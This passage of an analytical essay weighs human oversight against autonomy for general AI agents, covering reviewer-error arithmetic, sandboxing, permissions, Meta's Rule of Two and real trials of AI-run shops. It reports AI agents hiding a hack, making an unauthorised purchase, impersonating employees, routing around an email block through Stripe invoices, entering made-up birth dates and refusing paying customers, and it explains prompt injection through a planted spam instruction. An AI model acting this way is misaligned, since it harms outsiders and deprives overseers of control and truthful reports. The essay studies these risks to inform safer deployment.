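| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user keeps the hypotheses and data analysis and gives the agent the reading. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
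| Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the research, asking the user which literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over. |
| Approver | The agent picks the datasets and methods. It stops only for things like passwords and a final confirmation of the report's format. | The user approves or rejects what the agent proposes at those points. |
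| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

An agent writing a report may ask a user in the consultant role what format they want, but ask a user in the approver role to accept a format it has already chosen, such as a casual document with bullet points. A busy user will probably say yes, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at the approver level.

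They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. The first recommendation is awkward for companies that hope to supervise a general agent with little effort, because an operator still does most of the work.

A company could instead use the approver role and require approval for every dangerous action, but then somebody has to identify those actions, and Feng and colleagues doubt that agents can do this reliably. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. It is safer for ordinary software to hold every payment until a person confirms it, just as the refund agent's credentials limited what it could pay out.

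Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. This could be acceptable on practical grounds if the second agent catches enough of the first one's mistakes, but it fails on moral grounds because nobody can sue the second agent, dismiss it or vote it out of office.

### Why people should keep control anyway

Mitchell and colleagues make the best-known case against full autonomy, arguing mostly from risk. They collected descriptions of AI agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified 14 values that agents might help or harm, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and examined how each is affected as users hand over more control. Greater autonomy has mixed effects on some values, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. But they found that risks to privacy, security and safety grow with autonomy, partly because actions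 that look harmless individually can cause damage together. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset these harms, and concluded that developers should build only agents that people keep some control over.

This analysis considers what could go wrong but doesn't measure rates of harm at each level of autonomy. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows how valuable a human check can be when a mistake would be catastrophic, but one success can't show how often such checks succeed. The people involved could also consult other warning systems, whereas someone approving an agent's action may see only what the agent reports.

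Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" in two ways, and the first supports a ban much better than the second. Under the first, a fully autonomous agent can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and few companies would openly ask for an agent like that. The second, in their table of levels, covers any agent that creates and executes new code. Coding agents do this every day, often in a sealed-off test environment and with a programmer reviewing the result.

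They come closest to a moral argument when they answer people who want to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. They reply that even then, "humans should always maintain some level of control", but a survey of present risks can't show that this should always be so. They also accept that more autonomy makes a system more useful when the system is accurate and does what its developers intended.

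Narayanan argues for a permanent limit more directly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he considers a future in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He calls this future "already dystopian" because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic governance. Many safety researchers worry that such systems might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people never intended, but his objection applies to aligned systems too. He reasons similarly about peer review, where he thinks full automation would give AI systems control over the direction of research.

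He offers little argument for the point about companies, but one could be made from the power employers have over people's livelihoods. At present, a dismissed worker can appeal to someone who could have decided otherwise, and the public can fine, prosecute or replace people who abuse that power. If an AI system owned the company, there would be nobody behind it to hold responsible.

A critic could answer that large companies already spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels responsible, and that many workers would prefer a fair machine to a spiteful manager. This seems right about a single dismissal, but it is less convincing about a whole economy, where people would depend on the machines continuing to behave well and could not correct them.

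The moral argument for giving up autonomy includes a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that someone must be answerable for the decision. That may not require human review, since the law can hold a shop liable for every refund its agent wrongly refuses. The stronger claim is that a person should make the decision, and only this claim requires a person to be involved each time.

### When the agent outperforms its reviewer

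The practical and moral grounds support the same policy as long as agents make many mistakes. Once agents become reliable, the two grounds support different policies, because reviewers make mistakes too.

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 welfare claims and gets 2% of them wrong. An official reviews every decision, catches 70% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. Review cuts the agent's 200 errors to 60 but adds 98 new ones, for a total of 158, so it is still slightly worthwhile.

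Now suppose the agent improves until it gets only 0.5% wrong. The official misses 15 of its 50 errors and adds about 100 new ones, so review more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, to roughly 115. With these figures, review adds more errors than it removes once the agent's error rate drops below about 1.4%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users may make the result worse when the material is too complex for them to follow.

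On the practical ground, the welfare office should then stop reviewing routine claims, though it might still review the few that could do exceptional damage. Utah's plan for Doctronic follows this logic, since physicians review fewer renewals as evidence of safety accumulates. Someone who holds the stronger moral claim would keep the official in charge and accept about 65 extra wrong decisions per 10,000. That may be defensible for a decision to imprison someone, but it is hard to defend for a refund. Anyone who wants permanent human control should say which decisions justify the extra errors, because the people whose cases are decided wrongly will bear the consequences.

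The office could also compromise by letting the agent decide and giving every claimant the right to appeal to an official who can reverse the decision. This keeps someone answerable without requiring officials to review every case, though it protects only people who know how to appeal and are able to wait.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which proposes building human control into Microsoft's models. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that the company's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also treat any violation of the code as a failure, so that it has no reason to break a rule to finish a job. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft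 Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing the task.

Microsoft appeals to both grounds. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the incident was "a warning shot". The company also declares in the draft that "People matter more than AI", and it rejects legal personhood for AI models. Without that status, an AI system could not own a company in its own name, which would rule out part of the future Narayanan fears.

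The requirements Reuters describes are weaker than supervision, however. An agent could meet all of them while its user only observes, because even an observer has an off-switch. An off-switch can limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves for an hour, but not from a wrong payment that goes through in a second. A company using Microsoft's models would still have to decide which actions need approval. Microsoft also seems willing to give up some generality. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and rejects an unbounded system with high degrees of autonomy.

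Microsoft asked for public comments on the code over six weeks, ending in late October, and plans to train its models on the code afterwards. The code is meant to guide models developed in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Until Microsoft trains a model on the code, nobody can test whether it changes how an agent behaves.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who may set the limit

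Microsoft is choosing limits for its own models, while Anthropic tried to limit how a customer, the US government, used its Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Both grounds for human control apply to autonomous weapons. If a weapon picks the wrong target, nobody can undo the mistake, and Mitchell and colleagues add that such weapons raise serious questions of accountability and moral responsibility. But who should set the limit depends on which ground is the concern. A model's developer probably knows most about its errors, and so has good reason to refuse uses it considers unsafe. If the concern is that people must answer for the use of force, elected officials have a better claim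 than a company's executives, whom voters can't remove. That argument is strongest when a legislature sets the rules in public, and weaker when a defence department just refuses a supplier's conditions.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

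The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any developer that trains limits into a model has some such influence, and Microsoft will too if it adopts its code. The ruling could therefore make companies more reluctant to insist on human control when they sell to the government, even though neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable.

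## The case for giving up high stakes

A company that cannot list an agent's tasks in advance and does not want to pay someone to review the agent's actions can still limit a general agent to work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. The agent can then act alone, and the company keeps the breadth and speed that made the agent attractive.

Skipping human review can save a lot of time. If a person spent one minute checking each of the 10,000 websites that Shoham's agent reads overnight, the review would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, which would leave little reason to use the agent. If nobody checks and the agent misjudges 2% of the sites, its user wastes some time on dull ones and misses some good ones.

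Letting agents work without review also shows how they fail. In Utah, physicians caught Doctronic's doubtful renewals before anyone could see how they would have affected patients. A simulation can't supply this evidence, since it contains only the situations its designers thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of a small shop run by an AI model, cites this as one reason for a real trial. Such trials are better at revealing kinds of failure than at measuring rates, because an agent that gets 1% of stationery orders wrong may get a very different share of drug orders wrong.

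### Lowering the stakes by design

Deployers can choose work that is already low-stakes, or change the setting so that the same mistake does less harm, as the online shop did when it made refunds reversible for a week. Stein (2026) explains in *How are AI agents used?* that this works because the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to go wrong, while the agent's tools determine whether its errors can cause harm.

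The most thorough method is to give the agent a copy of the system in an isolated test environment, or sandbox. If a coding agent deletes every file there, the programmer can start a fresh copy. As long as the isolation holds, any damage the agent does stays inside the sandbox. But once the programmer installs the agent's code on a live website, a bug in that code can harm customers. A sandbox is also little help when the agent's job is to answer customers.

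If the agent has to work on the real system, the deployer can narrow its permissions, as the shop did with its refund agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take, so somebody has to specify those separately. The agent can still misuse the permissions it has.

Permissions are also hard to keep narrow when a single tool can do almost anything. Stein examined 177,436 public agent tools and found that tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a computer, drove the increase. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. These figures are rough because Stein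 estimated use from downloads and stakes from the occupations each tool supports. Still, they suggest that many deployers are widening permissions.

A spending cap limits the money that can leave an account. The refund agent's cap of $500 a day still allows $15,000 of bad payments in a 30-day month, so the right cap depends on how soon someone would notice them. The cap also does not cover debts the agent incurs by agreeing to a contract, the bill for running the model, or any costs to other people.

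Delaying an action by an hour or a day lets people cancel it, but only if someone notices the error in time. People are more likely to notice errors that come in clusters. An accountant will probably spot 200 wrong refunds from a single afternoon before the money goes out the next morning, but will probably miss a single wrong refund. Some actions, such as blocking fraud, also lose much of their value if they are delayed.

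When an agent destroys data that has been backed up, only the changes since the last backup are lost. Suppose the shop's $1 million disaster is the loss of its order records, and that with a good backup it would lose only a day's orders, worth $5,000. At the earlier rate of one disaster per 10,000 requests, the expected loss falls from $1 million a month to $5,000. This assumes that the agent can't also delete the backup and that someone has practised restoring it, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Backups also can't undo a sent email or the theft of a secret.

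The deployer can require a person's approval for irreversible actions and leave the rest to the agent. If only 100 of the shop's actions each month are irreversible, having a reviewer spend ten minutes on each would cost $500, compared with $10,000 for a quick look at every request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) places such checkpoints in the "harness", the software that turns a model's output into actions, so ordinary code can enforce them. Deciding which actions should require approval is difficult. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, but an office assistant that needs permission for every email saves little time.

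All six methods work best on the deployer's own property. A company can restore its own database but not a supplier's. Reid and colleagues find that the deployer can use fewer of the available controls as its agents begin to deal with other organisations, and then with strangers on the open internet.

### Planted instructions and the Rule of Two

An agent can also do harm because someone has deliberately misled it. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read, so attackers plant commands in web pages or emails, a technique known as prompt injection. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes this as an unsolved weakness in all large language models and gives the example of a spam message containing instructions for an email assistant to gather the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them to the attacker.

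The attack works only because the assistant reads untrusted content, can reach private data and can send information out. These three abilities make up the "lethal trifecta" that Willison wants developers to break by removing one. Meta builds on his idea by proposing that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers attacks meant to make the agent buy or delete something.

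The email assistant's design depends on which property is removed. The first version reads messages only from trusted senders. The second works in a test environment with no private data. The third reads everything, but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In Meta's other examples, a research assistant may visit any website and fill in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. A travel assistant searches the web and holds personal details, so a person confirms every booking and deposit. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

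The Rule of Two resembles Narayanan's claim in form, but it concerns attackers, while his concerns ordinary error. One of Meta's hypothetical designs is an internal coding agent that can change live company systems with few human interventions. It satisfies the rule because it reads only material from trusted authors. By Narayanan's standard, however, it comes close to having all three properties in his claim, and it could delete a live database without any attacker's help. Meta accepts that its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes.

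Conversely, an assistant that answers a hobby club's email is low-stakes as far as errors go, because members can easily correct a wrong meeting time. But if it can also read the secretary's private messages, an attacker could steal them.

Ordinary errors and attacks also need different engineering. The Economist suggested that AI developers should learn from Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in extra strength. Willison mostly agrees, but not on security. Halving an agent's error rate halves its ordinary losses, but an attacker may need only a few more attempts to succeed.

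### Shops run by a model

The best-known low-stakes trial began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model set prices and managed the stock. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was not to order far more than the shop could hold. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

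For the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models, gave the agent customer records and a web browser, and always showed it what it had paid for each item. The agent also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic gave it no means of payment, so that it had to check with a human before each purchase. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

The agent remained easy to fool. Anthropic reports that it was ready to agree in advance on the price of a January onion purchase, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. It also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Colleagues stopped both plans. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the second agent shared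 the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters testing a vending machine of this kind manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory.

These lessons cost little, since the proposed onion contract covered only $260 worth of onions. The same eagerness to please could cost a large company's purchasing department far more. But the shop was never fully autonomous. People approved its purchases and rescued it from bad deals, so the improved profits came from a model with human help.

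Andon Labs has since raised the stakes. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists decisions that no human approved first, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changes to work schedules. An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but a shop can easily survive getting any of these decisions wrong.

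The lab treated employment differently. It formally employs the workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" (launch post, quoted in Fortune, 2026). This arrangement was tested in August 2026, when one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but was not applying it. When the lab asked it to look up its own rules and assess the worker, Luna recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By then the shop had made sales but no profit.

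Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of it, with a budget of $21,000. By mid-May 2026 the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves, as Landymore (2026) describes in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

The budget limited Andon Labs' losses but did not protect anyone else. The agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also sent the police a permit application with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, calls it unethical to take time from people who never agreed to join an experiment. He wants a human to check outbound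 actions that affect others.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs defends its San Francisco store as a way to reveal failures before companies deploy such agents without oversight. That is a good reason to run the trials, but it doesn't answer Willison, because the lab could learn much the same from emails that a person stopped before they went out. His condition would burden ordinary companies, though, because so much office work is writing to outsiders.

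### Real businesses in late 2026

A small budget does not necessarily limit the total cost of deploying an agent. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a September trial in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers. Together they spent about $360 on transactions, well within their combined budget, but running the models cost about $2,800.

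Meanwhile they sent 2,797 emails, many to strangers. When email services blocked one agent, which ran on Qwen 3.8, it turned to the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices to customers. It sent 50 invoices for unsolicited work, totalling $12,350, and a second agent billed another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices, but it couldn't unsend the emails. The email block failed because the agent could still send emails through another tool it was allowed to use.

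Andon Labs published a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on 5 December. It lists 15 real businesses, five run by each of three leading models, and all of them lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a web presence. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, so the designers limited the harm to strangers and customers as well as to themselves.

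| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The total loss was $2,742, or 18% of the starting money, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first largely by doing very little and even turned away paying customers, so the ranking reflects caution more than business skill. The ban on cold outreach addressed the harm that Bottleneck Labs' budget had not prevented, but Faisal reports that Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have.

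The results also support the argument for real trials. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average balance of $15,515. That model's successor made no sales in the real trial. The tasks and durations differ too much for a direct comparison, but anyone who had planned a business around the simulation would have learned from the real trial, for a few hundred dollars, that simulated results may not carry over.

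### The valuable work left undone

Supporters of this arrangement admit that it excludes much of what customers want. Meta expects that some "highly sought-after use cases" will not fit its rule, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Anthropic expects that it will be hard to design guardrails that cover agents' odd behaviour without limiting their economic potential.

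Good work is often valuable for the same reason that bad work is harmful. A company pays an accountant well to file its taxes because a wrong return would be expensive. Designers can separate the value from the harm when people can inspect and discard the product, like a draft or code in a sandbox. Separating them is much harder when the work is valuable because it is final. For example, a supplier may refuse to ship goods if the buyer can still cancel the payment.

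## The case that nothing need be given up for long

A company has to believe that Narayanan's trade-off is temporary or already avoidable if it wants one agent to do all sorts of work, including making irreversible payments, without anyone checking first. One argument for this belief is that agents keep improving, though their reliability may not rise as fast as their capability. Without relying on future improvement, supporters can also argue that critics hold agents to a standard people don't meet, that software can do some of the checking, that insurance can pay for the remaining errors, and that some companies already combine generality, high stakes and autonomy.

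### Judging agents against people

An AI system's reliability is fairly judged by comparing it with whoever would otherwise do the work. Narayanan starts from the unreliability of general agents, but people are unreliable too. Keeping an AI system away from patients because it is wrong 17% of the time does them no good if their doctor would be wrong more often.

Microsoft researchers published a comparative study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also presents the study. MAI-DxO works in steps, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, whereas most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once. A program called an orchestrator runs a simulated panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask, which tests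 to order and when to revise its diagnosis.

The test was a simulation, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. The system receives a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. It then asks questions and orders medical tests through a "gatekeeper", a program that holds the full case record. When the system commits to a diagnosis, another program compares it with the true one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

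On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

On the hard cases, physicians with references missed 64 in every 100 and the system missed 17, so the system's average mistake would have to do almost four times as much harm as a physician's for the system to do more harm overall. As with the official who reviewed welfare claims, a doctor's review could make the results worse. A doctor who wrongly overruled 10% of the system's correct answers would lose about eight correct diagnoses in every 100 hard cases, and would have to fix about eight of the system's 17 mistakes to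 break even. That could be difficult because the 17 were probably among the hardest cases in the set, although spotting a wrong diagnosis may be easier than finding the right one.

However, Microsoft compared its system with individual generalists, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they weren't specialists working together, as doctors often do on baffling cases. The 47% on typical emergency cases may also understate what doctors achieve at work, because hospitals would probably have noticed if emergency doctors got more than half of such diagnoses wrong.

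The simulation also left out much of what makes medicine dangerous. When the system or a doctor orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result. This is sensible, because a refusal could hint that the test was irrelevant, but it means some of the evidence never came from a patient. Real patients can also forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or get worse while waiting for a scan, and the simulation includes none of this. An unnecessary biopsy can injure a real patient, but in the simulation it adds to the estimated cost. Since nobody received treatment, the study couldn't measure whether patients would have fared better.

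An earlier study in *Science* came closer to real practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of emergency patients the hospital had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that it was giving second opinions, not making decisions in real time or managing patients. Peter Brodeur, who co-led the study, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model might name the right disease and still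 suggest needless tests that could harm the patient.

A third study suggests that judging models by their final diagnosis makes them look better than they are. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardised cases during 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but that they did badly at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An unsupervised system needs that list early, because it should consider a heart attack before sending a patient home with a diagnosis of indigestion. Newer models may well do better.

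Agents should be judged against fallible people, and anyone who demands human review should have to meet the same standard. But MAI-DxO has met it only on written cases. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently. Microsoft has given no start date, and even this study would test the system's judgement without letting it act alone.

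### Letting software do the checking

A diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, but a computer can sometimes check a mathematical answer as soon as an agent produces it. Lean, the best-known program for this, requires both the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

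AI systems have settled famous problems with proofs checked by the software Lean. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean verified the proof. The same month, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a central question in optimisation. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes this result, which Lean also verified.

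With a checker like this, the agent's reliability hardly matters. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the agent can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. In the expected-loss formula, the share of uncaught errors falls almost to zero, and no person has to read the failures.

The checker must be extremely good, though. Suppose it wrongly passes one bad answer in 1,000, and the agent succeeds on one attempt in 1,000. A million attempts would then produce about 1,000 correct answers and about 1,000 bad ones that pass, so about half the answers the company accepts would be wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time could use the same checker quite safely, since only about one accepted answer in 9,000 would be wrong. Retrying until something passes is therefore safe with Lean, but much less safe with a handful of software tests.

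Few consequential jobs have anything as good as Lean.

| Work | What software can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step follows from the axioms | The formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind |
| Code with a formal specification | The code meets the specification on every input | The specification leaves out something users need |
| Ordinary code | The code passes the tests someone wrote | Cases that nobody thought to test |
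| Paying invoices | The amount matches the order and the account has enough money | The order was fraudulent or foolish |
| Diagnosis | The answer is consistent with the results so far | The patient has something else |

Even in the first row, somebody has to read the statement of the theorem. The statement may be a page long when the proof runs to thousands of lines, so a person can review far more work than before, but the review is still necessary. People also want things from a proof that Lean doesn't check. Five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force but complained that it did not properly credit earlier human work, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

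This approach is probably most promising for software whose purpose engineers can state exactly, such as encryption or the code that keeps one program from reading another's memory. A flaw in such software can harm millions of people, and a general agent could write the code and the proof without anyone reading either. Specifying a fair dismissal or a good purchase is much harder. Companies can check parts of such work mechanically, such as whether a payment is under its limit, but the harm usually comes from the part that needs judgement.

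### Paying for the errors that remain

Hospitals and accountants make mistakes that no checker catches, and they stay in business partly because they carry insurance. Narayanan named insurance as a possible way past the trade-off, and it would suit the small shop with a 1% monthly chance of losing $1 million. The shop might be able to afford a monthly premium somewhat above its average loss of $10,000. Insurance doesn't help if an agent's average losses are too high. A shop that expects to lose $1 million every month would have to pay more than that each month for full cover.

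Insurers have begun to sell policies for agents. In November 2026 Cowbell launched one for small and medium-sized US businesses that covers both their own losses and claims by others. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe outputs, or fails to stay within established controls. It also applies to manipulation by an attacker, discrimination and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. Several of these triggers make sense only if the business has set a scope, required approvals or established controls, so the policy suits a company that has already limited its agent better than one that has not.

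Other insurers sell narrower cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as underperforming models, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. Following Beazley, CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, according to McGee's *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026).

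Businesses are losing cover they may think they have. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a business interest in that gap, but Lucas's report is consistent with her claim.

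Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal reports that in August they were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. But cyber policies are usually written for break-ins. If a company lets an agent into its network to repair security holes, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there may be no hacker and no stolen password. Some in the industry are discussing two exclusions. One is for losses that a single model or platform causes at many companies at once. The other is for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which is the risk a company most needs to insure before it lets a general agent act alone in a high-stakes job.

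Insurers also have little loss data, which makes premiums hard to set. Suppose an agent has handled 100,000 requests without a disaster. At 95% confidence, the true disaster rate could still be as high as three in 100,000. At that rate, covering a $1 million loss costs $30 per request, or $300,000 a month for a shop with 10,000 monthly requests. If the true rate is one in ten million, the fair price is $1,000 a month. The insurer can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, and the shop can afford only the lower price.

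Insurers can sell cover before they know how risky an agent is by limiting what they promise. With payouts capped at $50,000, even the cautious price falls to $15,000 a month, though the shop still bears the other $950,000 of a $1 million loss. Insurers can also write short policies and raise the price after the first claims, or start with the rates for insuring human professionals and adjust them after testing the agent. Another option is to monitor the agent at work. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has raised $10 million, which ten losses of $1 million would use up unless other insurers shared the risk.

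Insurers have the advantage of being able to pool experience from many customers. One shop would need 25 years to handle the three million requests, but 300 similar shops would handle them in a month. The pooled data is most useful for setting a price when all 300 shops use the same agent in the same way. But then one bad update could produce 300 claims on the same afternoon, and insurers want to exclude losses of that kind.

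Insurance can probably make ordinary commercial errors bearable within a few years, because the losses are moderate and claims will accumulate quickly. It is a weaker answer for medicine or policing. A payment after a wrong dose helps the hospital financially, and perhaps the patient's family, but it doesn't undo the harm to the patient.

### Agents that may already combine all three

The most direct way to refute Narayanan is to point to an agent that works with all three properties. The best candidates may be the AI systems that write code for the companies that build them. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. A coding agent is general by any reasonable standard, and some of that code presumably runs services that many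 customers depend on.

Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work, which would make this supervised work. But it also reported that the daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reviewing code in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours to review 45 times as much with the same care. Engineers probably read some changes closely and rely on automated tests or other agents for the rest. If so, some code may already reach customers without anyone reading it.

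Trading agents are less clearly general, but their stakes are more clearly high. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites the brokerage Robinhood, which had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. These agents can follow many strategies and read any kind of news, but their job is trading. A bad trade may cost one customer $50 and another their retirement savings. We also can't tell from the number of accounts how many customers confirm each trade, or how many make money.

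Small individual accounts don't guarantee low stakes overall, either. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. With no attacker involved, the agents deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the model, and a way to freeze orders without waiting for the model, removed the effect. They also examined the code of seven published academic designs and found that none enforced such limits outside the model. These were research releases that couldn't place real orders, so Robinhood's safeguards may be better.

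| Candidate | General? | High-stakes? | Unreviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked by Lean | Often, since general models can write them | Rarely, since a failed attempt costs only computing time | Yes, apart from the statement |
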